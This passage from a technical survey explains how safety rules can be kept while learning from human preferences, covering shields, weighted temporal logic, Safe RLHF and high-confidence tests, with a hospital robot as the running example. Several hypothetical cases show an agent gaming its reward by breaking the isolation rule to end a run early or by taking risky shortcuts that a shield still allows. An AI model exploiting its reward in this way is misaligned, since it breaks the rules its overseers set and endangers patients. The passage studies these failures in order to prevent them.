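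The engineer can also make *violated* a terminal state, which ends the training run, so the robot can no longer collect the 264 points for driving around after an early entry. But comparisons don't fix a zero point for the scores, and the zero point matters when a run can end early. Suppose the reward model's scores average −0.1 per step. A robot with 200 steps left would lose 20 points by carrying on and only 10 by entering the room, so it would do better to break the rule and end the run.

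Shifting the scores so that none is negative removes this incentive. A robot that can stay out of the room then never gains by entering deliberately, provided that the step into the room scores less than 10. It can still gain by risking an accidental entry. A shortcut with a 4% chance of sliding into the room lowers the expected total by 0.4 points in penalties, plus 4% of the reward still to come. If the shortcut otherwise has an advantage of 2.2 points, the risk is worth taking unless the robot expects to earn more than 45 points in the rest of the run.

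Lexicographic ordering ranks policies by safety first and uses preference only to break ties, so it needs no exchange rate between the two. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that under such an ordering, the smallest improvement in the first objective outweighs any improvement in the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for such objectives and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Once training has converged, no number of preferred fragments can outweigh a violation, but the agent may still violate the rule while it learns.

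This ordering secures the lowest achievable risk, but that risk may still be higher than the hospital can accept, or achieving it may make the robot useless. If staying at base carries no risk and every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk, the robot stays at base. Exact ties are also rare when the agent estimates risks from samples, so the engineer has to treat nearly equal risks as ties. Within that tolerance, preference can again outweigh safety.

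### Learning the machine from comparisons

An algorithm can also learn the machine itself from staff comparisons. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that chooses which sequences of labels to compare. It adapts Dana Angluin's classic L* method, which queries a teacher for the value of individual sequences, proposes an automaton, and checks with the teacher whether it is correct. REMAP replaces the value queries with comparisons, in which the teacher says only which of two sequences is better or that they are equal.

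REMAP keeps its results in a table. The rows are sequences seen so far, the columns are possible continuations, and each cell holds a variable for the unknown reward. The teacher's answers become constraints such as $x > y$ or $x = y$, and REMAP merges variables that the teacher calls equal. Rows with the same entries stand for the same state of the machine.

For the isolation rule, let the possible events be clearance and entry, and the possible rewards 0 and −10. The first comparisons show that clearance alone is as good as an empty run (both have reward $x$), that entry alone is worse (reward $y$), and that nothing afterwards makes up for it. Two states fit these comparisons, one acceptable and one violated. A constraint solver finds rewards that satisfy $x > y$, namely $x = 0$ and $y = -10$. The proposed machine forbids every entry, even after clearance.

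The teacher rejects it with a counterexample, "clearance, then entry", and gives the correct reward for that sequence, 0. The empty run and the run with clearance now have to be different states, because entry leads to different results from each. REMAP adds a column to tell them apart:

| Run so far | Value now | Value after an entry |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $x$ | $y$ |
| clearance | $x$ | $x$ |
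| entry | $y$ | $y$ |

The three distinct rows are *waiting*, *released* and *violated*, and the teacher accepts the new machine.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always terminates with the smallest correct machine. For $n$ states and $k$ reward values, it proposes at most $n+k-1$ machines. That limit is four in this example, where REMAP needed two. The number of comparisons grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

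These guarantees assume a teacher who can recognise any wrong machine. Testing each proposed machine on random sequences gives a weaker guarantee: with a chosen confidence, the final machine misclassifies at most a chosen share of sequences from the same distribution. For 95% confidence and a 1% error rate, the first proposal needs 369 test sequences, and each later proposal needs about 69 more than the one before. The error rate may not hold for the sequences that a trained robot produces, since these may follow a different distribution.

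In tests on 14 gridworld tasks, the exact version always found the right machine, and the sampling version did so more often with more samples. The teacher was a program that gave consistent answers. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work, but a hospital would encounter them immediately. If staff get one comparison in 100 wrong, a set of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. A mistake can contradict other answers, leaving the solver with no solution, or it can be consistent with them and lead the solver to the wrong machine.

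The teacher must also give the correct reward for each counterexample, so somebody still has to decide that an early entry is worth −10. Even a perfectly learned machine only specifies a reward, and adding a preference score to that reward brings back the trade-offs above.

### Training the formula into the policy

A reward for satisfying a formula may also come too rarely to learn from. In the experiment with coloured regions, the agent would earn nothing for the formula until it had visited all three, but it could collect bonuses from the start. Shah and colleagues therefore reward partial progress. Their method, CyclER, lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each run, it picks the path the agent got furthest along and gives a share of the reward for each transition completed. It doesn't reward the same transition twice before the agent reaches an accepting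 state, so the agent can't earn more by repeating one easy step.

The comparison method, LCER, used the formula's reward without this shaping. Researchers tested both on the coloured regions and on two simulated robot tasks:

| Task | CyclER: accepting visits | CyclER: ordinary reward | LCER: accepting visits | LCER: ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions | 2.0 | 45.3 | 0 | 103.4 |
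| Zones | 1.8 | −27.8 | 0 | −3.8 |
| Buttons | 2.6 | 30.4 | 0 | 118.8 |

LCER agents earned more ordinary reward on all three tasks but never completed the formula's task. A hospital that compared agents only by average reward would have chosen them. When Shah and colleagues removed the ordinary reward, LCER agents averaged 0.8 visits on the coloured-regions task and 0.6 on the buttons task, so the ordinary reward had partly kept them from completing the formula's task. CyclER's theorem guarantees that the best policy for its reward satisfies the formula with nearly the highest possible probability. It doesn't guarantee that training finds this policy, and the general limits on learning infinite-horizon formulas still apply. The visit counts are averages over 50 runs and don't bound the rate of violations.

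Another approach puts the formula into the training loss. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train transformers that predict a run one token at a time from recorded data. They use LTL over finite traces and minimise

$$L = \alpha L_\varphi + (1-\alpha) L_D, \qquad L_\varphi = -\ln \hat P(\text{run satisfies } \varphi)$$

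where $L_D$ measures how badly the model predicts the recorded runs. To estimate $\hat P$, they sample runs from the model and pass them through a version of the automaton that works with probabilities. Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the network to make satisfaction more likely.

The experiments used two kinds of transformer on one gridworld with bombs, with three training runs per setting. A Decision Transformer trained without the formula hit a bomb every time, and weighting the formula at up to $\alpha = 0.4$ changed nothing. At 0.6 the agent avoided all bombs but never reached the goal. At 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached the goal in every test. A Trajectory Transformer improved much less. The share of runs that satisfied "never hit a bomb" rose from 35.3% to 49.9%, and the share that also reached the goal rose from 1.8% to 4.7%.

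Ansarifard and colleagues prove no bound on violations, and their loss penalizes rare ones only slightly. Raising satisfaction from 99% to 99.9% lowers $L_\varphi$ by only 0.009. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a model with 99% satisfaction gets a lower total loss than one with 99.9% if its prediction loss on the recorded runs is 0.04 lower, even though it breaks the rule ten times as often.

### Preference pairs from a model checker

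When a language model writes plans, a program can replace the human rater. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked Llama2-7B for driving instructions, such as the steps for turning right at a traffic light. The model then rephrased its steps in a fixed vocabulary of propositions and actions, and a parser turned them into an automaton. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite model, checked whether this automaton followed 15 traffic rules in a hand-built model of the road. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one that satisfied more rules became the preferred one.

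Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without fitting a separate reward model. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. One early plan for the right turn checked for cars from the left, waited for pedestrians, and then turned without checking for cars again. The model checker found the sequence of events in which this plan causes a collision. The researchers argue that a human reader would hardly notice the problem.

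An agent that satisfies 90% of 15 rules on average still breaks one or two per plan. Counting rules also treats them as equally important, so a hospital plan that broke only the isolation rule would rank above one that followed it but broke two parking rules. Later work avoids this by requiring full compliance. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) drops the ranking and fine-tunes only on plans that pass every specification. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, keeps preference pairs but accepts only those in which one attempt passes every check and the other fails.

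An automaton can also rank whole runs to provide the data for a reward model. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) ranks a run higher if it completes more subgoals in the right order, with distance to the next subgoal as a minor factor. The paper proves that the resulting policy is near-optimal if the rankings are consistent, the reward model can represent the true objective, and the agent explores enough. The isolation rule shows a limit of learning from such rankings. If the automaton prefers the compliant run in every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are infinitely far apart. Training stops at some finite difference, which becomes the new penalty for a violation.

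*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) handles rules that have not been written as formulas. A language model judges whether a plan obeys a rule in plain English, and a small network, trained on a model checker's verdicts, estimates how likely that judgement is to be right. *RepV* uses these estimates to rank plans for fine-tuning. The network was over 90% accurate in four driving and navigation settings, and fine-tuning raised the share of compliant plans by up to 15%. The method's "probabilistic guarantee" is an estimate of the probability that a verdict is correct. *RepV* also calls a plan "safe" when the language model's verdict matches the model checker's, even if both verdicts are that the plan breaks the rule.

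*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language model agent's plans at the level of whole tasks. When a model checker passes a plan, it proves that the plan obeys the formula within the model of the road or ward, provided every action succeeds. Fine-tuning the language model doesn't extend this proof to the next plan it writes. The hospital could still have a proof for every plan the robot carries out by checking each one first and rejecting those that fail.

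## Learning preferences with a safety guarantee

When an engineer adds a learned preference score to a penalty for breaking a safety rule, enough preferred behaviour can outweigh a violation. Researchers have tried to prevent this in two ways. The first restricts the scoring function so that no set of human comparisons can make a violating run score higher than a compliant one. The second trains a policy on learned scores, tests it on fresh data, and withholds it if it fails. The first needs the rule written as a formula, while the second can learn from people what counts as harm.

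### Scoring runs with a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes numerical signals such as distance and speed. Its basic conditions have the form $f(s_t) \ge 0$. For "the robot stays at least half a metre from people", $f$ is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5, so its value is the margin by which the robot meets the condition. Robustness combines these margins into one score for the whole run. Weighted STL multiplies them by positive weights along the way:

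| Formula | Robustness $\rho$ | Weighted robustness $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(s_t) \ge 0$ | $f(s_t)$ | $f(s_t)$ |
| not φ | $-\rho(\varphi)$ | $-r(\varphi)$ |
| φ and ψ | $\min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))$ | $\min(w_1 r(\varphi), w_2 r(\psi))$ |
| φ or ψ | $\max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))$ | $\max(w_1 r(\varphi), w_2 r(\psi))$ |
| always φ | smallest $\rho(\varphi)$ over all steps | smallest $w_t\, r(\varphi)$ over all steps |
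| eventually φ | largest $\rho(\varphi)$ over all steps | largest $w_t\, r(\varphi)$ over all steps |

For "φ until ψ", the score at each step $t'$ is the smaller of ψ's robustness at $t'$ and φ's lowest robustness up to $t'$. The formula's robustness is the highest of these scores, and the weighted version again multiplies both parts by weights. A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

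Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learn the weights from pairwise comparisons. The engineer writes the formula, and people's choices affect only the weights. Some other methods infer the formula itself from feedback.

Suppose the hospital robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people and never exceed 1.5 metres per second. The table gives each run's smallest margin on both conditions:

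| Run | Distance margin | Speed margin | Unweighted score | Score with weights 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without weights, B ranks above A. If staff prefer A, the learner can halve the weight on speed, which moves A ahead. Run C, which came too close to somebody, ranks last in both columns and would rank last with any positive weights.

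The proof works upwards from the basic conditions, which carry no weights. Multiplying a number by a positive weight doesn't change its sign. A minimum is positive if all its entries are positive and negative if at least one is negative. A maximum is negative if all its entries are negative and positive if at least one is positive. The sign of each result therefore depends only on the signs that go into it, and negation reverses the sign with or without weights. Step by step, $r$ and $\rho$ keep the same sign all the way up to the complete formula, so for any positive weights

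$$r(\text{satisfying run}) > 0 > r(\text{violating run})$$

If a porter prefers a violating run to a compliant one, no weights can reproduce that choice. The learner then looks for weights that reproduce as many of the other comparisons as possible. A planner that picks the highest-scoring run will pick a compliant one whenever one is available.

This form also limits which preferences people can express. If run A has a larger margin than run B on every condition at every step, no positive weights can rank B above A. Staff who like fast deliveries couldn't express this through a speed limit alone, because a slower run always has more margin. The engineer would have to add a condition that favors speed, such as delivery within 30 minutes.

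The guarantee covers individual runs but not their average. Suppose one plan scores 0.5 in 96% of runs and −0.1 in the other 4%, while a second plan always scores 0.3. The first plan has the higher average, 0.476, so an agent trained to maximise average robustness would choose it and break the rule in 4% of runs.

### The driving study

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight participants in two simulated driving scenarios. In one, a car approached a stop sign, and in the other, a pedestrian was crossing the road in front of the car. They generated 100 rule-following runs for each scenario and arranged them into 50 pairs. For each participant, they fitted every model to 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15, over ten random splits.

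They learned the weights in two ways. Random sampling drew 1,000 sets of weights between 0 and 1 and kept one that matched the participant's choices well. Gradient-based training started from several sets and improved each of them gradually. The baselines were a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes. Average accuracy on the test pairs was:

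| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient-based | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With random sampling, weighted STL predicted people's choices at least as well as the baselines, so restricting the form of the score did not visibly worsen predictions here. The differences are small for a study of eight people. Participants also sometimes changed their answers when asked the stop-sign questions again, and every method was less accurate for the less consistent participants.

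All of these pairs contained only rule-following runs. To test safety for one participant, the researchers simulated 100 violations at the stop sign, paired each with a rule-following run, and checked which run each model preferred. The first column below gives the results after training on only the 50 safe pairs. For the second, they added 50 of the safe–unsafe pairs to the training data and tested on the other 50.

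| Method | Chose the safe run, trained on safe pairs only | Chose the safe run, trained with unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

Weighted STL's result follows from the proof, so the test is more informative about the baselines. Trained only on safe runs, both did worse than chance, even though their inputs included each run's unweighted robustness. No training example had linked a negative value to an unacceptable run. Adding unsafe examples to the training data helped a lot, but the support vector machine's perfect score on 50 pairs is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 6% on similar pairs. Karagulle and colleagues also note that simulated violations may not look like real ones.

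### Ties and smoothed scores

Some rules give every compliant run the same score. A full stop requires a speed of exactly zero, which in STL means both $v \ge 0$ and $-v \ge 0$. The robustness of that pair is

$$\min(v, -v) = -|v|$$

which is never above zero. A formula that requires a full stop therefore can't have positive robustness. A car that obeys it perfectly scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the learner can't rank one good stop above another.

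Karagulle and colleagues replace the equality with a signal that is $+\infty$ when the condition holds and $-\infty$ when it doesn't. If the car stops properly, $+\infty$ doesn't affect the minimum, so the remaining conditions determine the score. Otherwise, the whole formula scores $-\infty$.

The isolation rule works the same way because *enter* and *cleared* are either true or false. If the engineer joins it to the distance and speed limits with "and", every run with an early entry scores $-\infty$, and the other conditions determine how the remaining runs rank. On its own, the isolation rule would give every compliant run $+\infty$, and staff preferences could not change those scores.

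Gradient-based training brings a different risk. It needs smooth functions, so it replaces the minimum and maximum with approximations, and these can change a sign. One common smooth minimum is a weighted average that favours small values:

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{-\beta x_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i}}$$

Suppose a run has a margin of −0.1 at one step and 1 at another. With $\beta = 10$, the smoothed minimum is almost exactly −0.1, but with $\beta = 1$ it is about +0.17, so the violating run appears compliant. Karagulle and colleagues used a very large $\beta$ and warn that reducing it to help training converge may invalidate the guarantee. An engineer can avoid the problem by smoothing only during training and then scoring runs with the exact minimum and maximum, which restores the guarantee if the learned weights are all positive.

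### Finding the best weights

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, give an exact method for finding the weights that match the most comparisons. Neither random sampling nor gradient-based training is guaranteed to find them. The problem is difficult because unknown weights multiply each other in nested formulas, which makes the constraints nonlinear.

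A logarithm turns these products into sums, because $\log(w_1 w_2 x) = \log w_1 + \log w_2 + \log x$. It also preserves order, so it doesn't change which entry is smallest or largest. But a logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, and even a compliant run can fail some part of a formula. For example, "the robot eventually reaches the ward" has a negative margin at every step before arrival.

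The method therefore first removes every part whose sign differs from that of the whole formula, because such a part can't determine the score under any positive weights. The remaining values are all positive if the run satisfies the formula and all negative if it violates it. When they are negative, the method takes logarithms of their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which good solvers exist.

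In a simulated navigation task with five pairs of runs, reversing a single preference was enough to change the robot's planned path. The researchers also trained the method to rank Formula 1 drivers using the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza, then used it to predict the 2025 order. When they left out cars that didn't start or finish, the method ordered 92.9% of training pairs correctly, compared with an average of 86.7% for random sampling. On the 2025 race, the figures were 81.7% and 82.5%, so fitting the training data better didn't lead to better predictions. The solver had a four-hour limit, and the weights may not be the best possible if it stops early.

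The choice of formula mattered more. With all cars included, the method ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in the 2025 race. Without the condition on lap times, it fitted the earlier races better, ordering 90.2% of pairs correctly, but got only 64.7% right in 2025. The safety guarantee holds for any positive weights, so neither a poor fit nor an early stop affects it.

### A learned limit on average harm

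Nobody has a formula for "this answer is harmful", so a language model's developers can't use weighted STL to rule out harmful answers. They can learn a cost from people's judgements instead. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to combine this kind of constraint with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They also labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise.

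The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model $C$. Comparisons alone wouldn't set a zero point for $C$, but the safety labels do. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is 0:

$$P(y \text{ is unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(y)}}$$

Unsafe answers should have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the crowdworkers' label for 85% to 96% of answers, depending on the training round.

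Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they limited the average instead, $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$, where developers can raise $d$ to make the limit stricter. Training subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raises $\lambda$ while the average is above the limit, and lowers it when the average is below. This removes the need to choose a fixed weight, and in their experiments it balanced reward and cost better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

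Three rounds of training reduced the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% for Alpaca-7B, a small language model. However, the method does not guarantee that a trained model will meet even the average limit. A model can also meet that limit while giving some seriously harmful answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies the constraint when $d = 0$.

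### A test before release

HC-RLHF, the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a statistical test. It follows the Seldonian framework, a design for learning algorithms that limits how often they return an unacceptable result. The developer chooses a cost limit $\tau$ and an error rate $\delta$, and then the method proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to harm comparisons.
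2. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a candidate on the first set under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a safety margin to stay below $\tau$.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost from the second set. Return the candidate if the bound is at most $\tau$, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The margin in step 3 is larger than the one in the final test because the algorithm checks many versions of the model on the same data during training, and one of them may look safe by luck. If the method returns no model, the developer can keep the old one or collect more data.

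For $m$ test answers with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

At 95% confidence, $t$ is about 1.65 for large samples. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 1. With 1,000 answers, the bound is −0.05 + 0.052 = 0.002, so the candidate fails. With 2,000 answers, it is −0.05 + 0.037 = −0.013, so the candidate passes. A candidate that fails with 1,000 answers may still be safe, but there are too few answers to establish that at this confidence level.

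Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a model above the cost limit with probability at most $\delta$. This probability covers all attempts, including those that return nothing, which count as safe, so it isn't the probability that a released model is unsafe. If every candidate's true average cost is slightly above the limit, up to 5% of them pass, and every released model is unsafe. Retraining each month gives such a candidate more chances to pass.

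The proof assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the sample average follows a bell curve. Large samples usually come close to this, but rare, extreme costs can prevent it. Suppose costs follow a bell curve around −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1, except that one answer in 10,000 costs 1,000. The true average is then +0.05, which is above the limit, but 2,000 test answers have an 82% chance of including no extreme case. The candidate therefore passes about 59% of the time rather than 5%.

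HC-RLHF can instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve but requires costs to stay within a known range and needs far more data. If costs lie between −5 and 5, a candidate with an average cost of −0.05 needs about 60,000 answers to pass, compared with about 1,100 for the t-test.

### What the bound measures

Even if all these assumptions hold, the bound limits the average output of a learned cost model. It doesn't cover each answer, and it doesn't cover actual harm. If $H$ is the actual harm on the same scale, then

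$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}[C] + \mathbb{E}[H - C]$$

The test bounds only the first term on the right. If the cost model underestimates harm by an average of 0.02, a candidate with a bound of −0.013 could have an average harm of up to 0.007, which is above the limit. At the hospital, a cost model fitted to staff judgements may give an early entry a low cost, because the recordings don't show clearance. More test runs would tighten the bound on that cost without bringing it closer to the real risk of infection.

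The zero point of HC-RLHF's cost model is also arbitrary, because the model is fitted only to comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding 0.1 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would raise an average of −0.05 to +0.05 and reverse the test result. A cost below zero therefore doesn't mean "harmless" unless the developer checks the scale against answers that people have judged harmful or harmless.

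Chittepu and colleagues tried HC-RLHF on three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. The learned cost model scored 97% to 99% of the resulting answers as safe. When both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF gave safe answers, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's answer in 70% of cases for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. On 100 other prompts, the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare answers from the two versions of Llama:

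| GPT-4's criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

To check the guarantee, they ran the full procedure 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta$ at 10%. Every candidate passed its test, so the procedure never used its option to return no model. None of the candidates exceeded the cost limit on a large separate data set. Zero failures in 30 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the result fits the guarantee but is a weak test of it.

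In another experiment, they tightened the cost limit for Llama in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran each setting only once. All these evaluations relied on learned models or GPT-4, so they don't show how harmful people would have found the answers.

### Other limits on learned behaviour

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution. For every cost level, the new policy should be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed it. If the reference never produces an answer with a cost above 0, one answer in ten with a cost of 5 violates the condition, even if the other nine are good. Training only approximates this condition, and the limit is only as safe as the reference policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*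 (2026) also uses a learned reward and cost, but it balances them while the language model generates its answer and leaves the model itself unchanged.

In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) present POSTPI, an algorithm that starts from an initial policy and a set of comparisons. They prove that the probability of it returning a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward, which nobody observes, is at most $\delta$. They also report that this guarantee held reliably in simulated safety tasks. For the hospital, it would protect against a retrained robot that serves staff worse than the old one. It wouldn't protect the isolation room, because "worse" refers to what the raters value. If they really prefer faster runs with early entries, a robot that enters early more often counts as an improvement.

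A hospital may also want to learn only from existing recordings. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses a fixed set of comparisons from two groups of people. It maximises the first group's reward while keeping the expected reward of the second, protected group above a threshold. The porters could be the first group and the infection-control team the second. The paper proves guarantees for a finite number of comparisons, but they hold only on average over a fixed distribution of prompts, so they don't cover single prompts or answers, or a change in the distribution.

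Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, present PreSa, a method that trains a policy without reward or cost models. It learns directly from comparisons and from labels that mark short segments of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They prove a bound on how well the policy's probabilities separate safe segments from unsafe ones in new data from the same distribution. They infer that a policy that is safe on the recordings will very probably stay safe when deployed. But the bound covers only segments from the recorded distribution, and the trained policy may reach situations that the recordings don't contain.

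In two simulated driving tasks with real human feedback, evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for an adapted version of Safe RLHF. In simulations with known costs, PreSa still exceeded the cost limit in three of the 17 tasks that the paper reports in detail.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) moves the dangerous part of training into a simulator. The method, DROPJ, first learns this simulator, called a world model, from recordings of past runs. A person then steers the agent inside it and deliberately visits unsafe states. The person compares pairs of clips from these sessions and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. The deployed agent plans its actions using the world model and a reward model learned from these choices and reasons.

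DROPJ gives more weight to choices made for safety. It treats an ordinary choice as a 75% chance that the person prefers the chosen clip and a choice made for safety as a 100% chance, so a safety choice pushes the two clips' scores further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues say this proves that the reward model prioritises safety, but their argument covers only how training pushes the reward model and gives no limit on violations afterwards.

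During training, the agent never acts in the real environment, so it can't cause harm there. But the recordings must include some real or staged failures, or the simulator can't reproduce what happens in unsafe states. In a car-racing game, DROPJ's car spent less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons, but it earned less reward than the best of them.

DROPJ's car stayed almost entirely off the grass when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did much more damage. The method partly withstood error rates of up to 10% in these answers, but broke down above 15%.

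## Which guarantees survive a change of reward

Whenever staff add comparisons, the hospital refits its reward model and fine-tunes the robot's policy on the new scores. An absolute shield, which allows no risk of a violation, keeps its guarantee through any number of these updates because its proof doesn't involve the reward. Most other guarantees depend on how the trained policy behaves, so a new reward can weaken or void them.

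### Why the reward doesn't matter to an absolute shield

Let $W$ be the winning region and $A_W(s)$ the set of actions the shield allows in state $s$. By construction, every response in the environment model to an allowed action leads back into $W$. If the robot starts in $W$ and the shield executes only allowed actions, then at every step

$$s_t \in W,\; a_t \in A_W(s_t) \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+1} \in W$$

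The robot therefore stays in $W$ for the whole run, and no state in $W$ violates the rule. Because the policy only proposes actions, this holds even if the policy is untrained, is trained on a reward that gives 10,000 points for an early entry, or is swapped for another halfway down the corridor.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for safety filters, control engineering's equivalent of shields. The theorem covers every sequence of policies a learning algorithm might produce. The paper also proves that the filter need not reduce long-run performance. If the filter blocks only what it must, the best policy trained and run with it performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The hospital could therefore compute one filter and reuse it for every later reward, as long as the robot's dynamics and the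 definition of a violation stay the same.

### What the argument assumes

The proof has five premises: every action passes through the shield, the environment model is conservative, the labels are correct, the action set is the one the shield was built for, and a safe action is always available. A new reward doesn't directly violate any of these premises, but fine-tuning can undermine all of them.

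An engineer might switch the shield off to speed up fine-tuning in a simulator, which is harmless there, but the shield no longer protects anyone if the new control software then sends commands straight to the motors. The run must also start in the winning region, with the automaton in the right state. If installing an update resets the automaton to *open* while a room is under isolation, the shield will let the robot in. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) draw starting states for training runs at random and reject any from which their filter can't find a safe plan.

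Fine-tuning can take the robot to places where the model is wrong, even though it doesn't change how the brakes work. Suppose the model assumes level floors, an error that didn't show under the old policy because that policy never used the ramp. If staff prefer faster runs, the new policy may start using the ramp, and the robot may need more room to stop than the model allows.

People may also change their behaviour around a faster robot. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for robots that play against opponents. A policy that keeps its average cost within a limit against its training opponents may exceed that limit against a new one. They therefore train their filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. Similarly, a hospital model that allows any physically possible human movement would remain valid when people's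 habits change.

Some filters only approximate the winning region. Oh and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. A recovery-based filter, whose backup policy had to be able to stop the car safely, had no violations in five training runs per task. A filter that used a neural network to estimate which states were safe had fewer violations than two methods without a filter, but still had some. The invariance argument doesn't apply to this second kind of filter, since an unsafe action may pass whenever the network is wrong.

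The labels can become less accurate because the policy visits different places. In one case, a preference for the dark corridor raised the rate of missed signs from 0.59% to 4.51%. Fine-tuning can also change the detector if it shares layers with the policy.

A new policy may come with new actions or different timing. In the corridor example, the shield lets a robot at position 4 and speed 1 hold its speed, because one step takes it to position 5, where it can still stop. If the new policy decides only every two steps, the same command takes the robot to position 6, inside the isolation room. The engineer has to recompute the shield for the new timing, and the shield should reject any action it has no entry for.

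Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield always leaves at least one safe action, but the proof covers only a shield acting alone. Suppose the supplier ships the new policy with its own filter, which forbids stopping in front of a fire door at position 5. At that position and speed 0, the isolation shield allows only holding, which the supplier's filter forbids, so no action is left. The engineer should instead compute a single shield for both rules, which would stop the robot earlier.

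### Small risks that add up

A probabilistic shield that checks each action separately gives a weaker guarantee, and a new reward can exploit the difference. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a 10% limit on the risk of a violation within four steps. Suppose one action carries a 6% risk each time and another carries none. As with the repeated shortcuts past the isolation room, the risky action passes every time because the robot could always take the safe one afterwards. A policy that takes the risky action at all four steps has a total risk of

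$$1 - 0.94^4 \approx 0.22$$

If the old policy took the risky action at random in one step out of ten, its total risk was about 2.4%. The hospital could have tested that policy, found it well within the limit, and then exceeded the limit by fine-tuning on a reward that favours the risky action. The shield would have worked as designed throughout. Under any reward, it guarantees only that each action has at most a 10% chance of causing an immediate violation, provided some action always passes. Over four steps, that allows a total risk of up to 34%.

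In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), an experiment shows the effect of the reward. The task was to manage a device's power so that it served as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. A greedy agent trained on the original reward, while a timid agent trained on a modified reward that favoured safe choices. A third agent acted at random. With a limit of 1% on the total risk, the results were:

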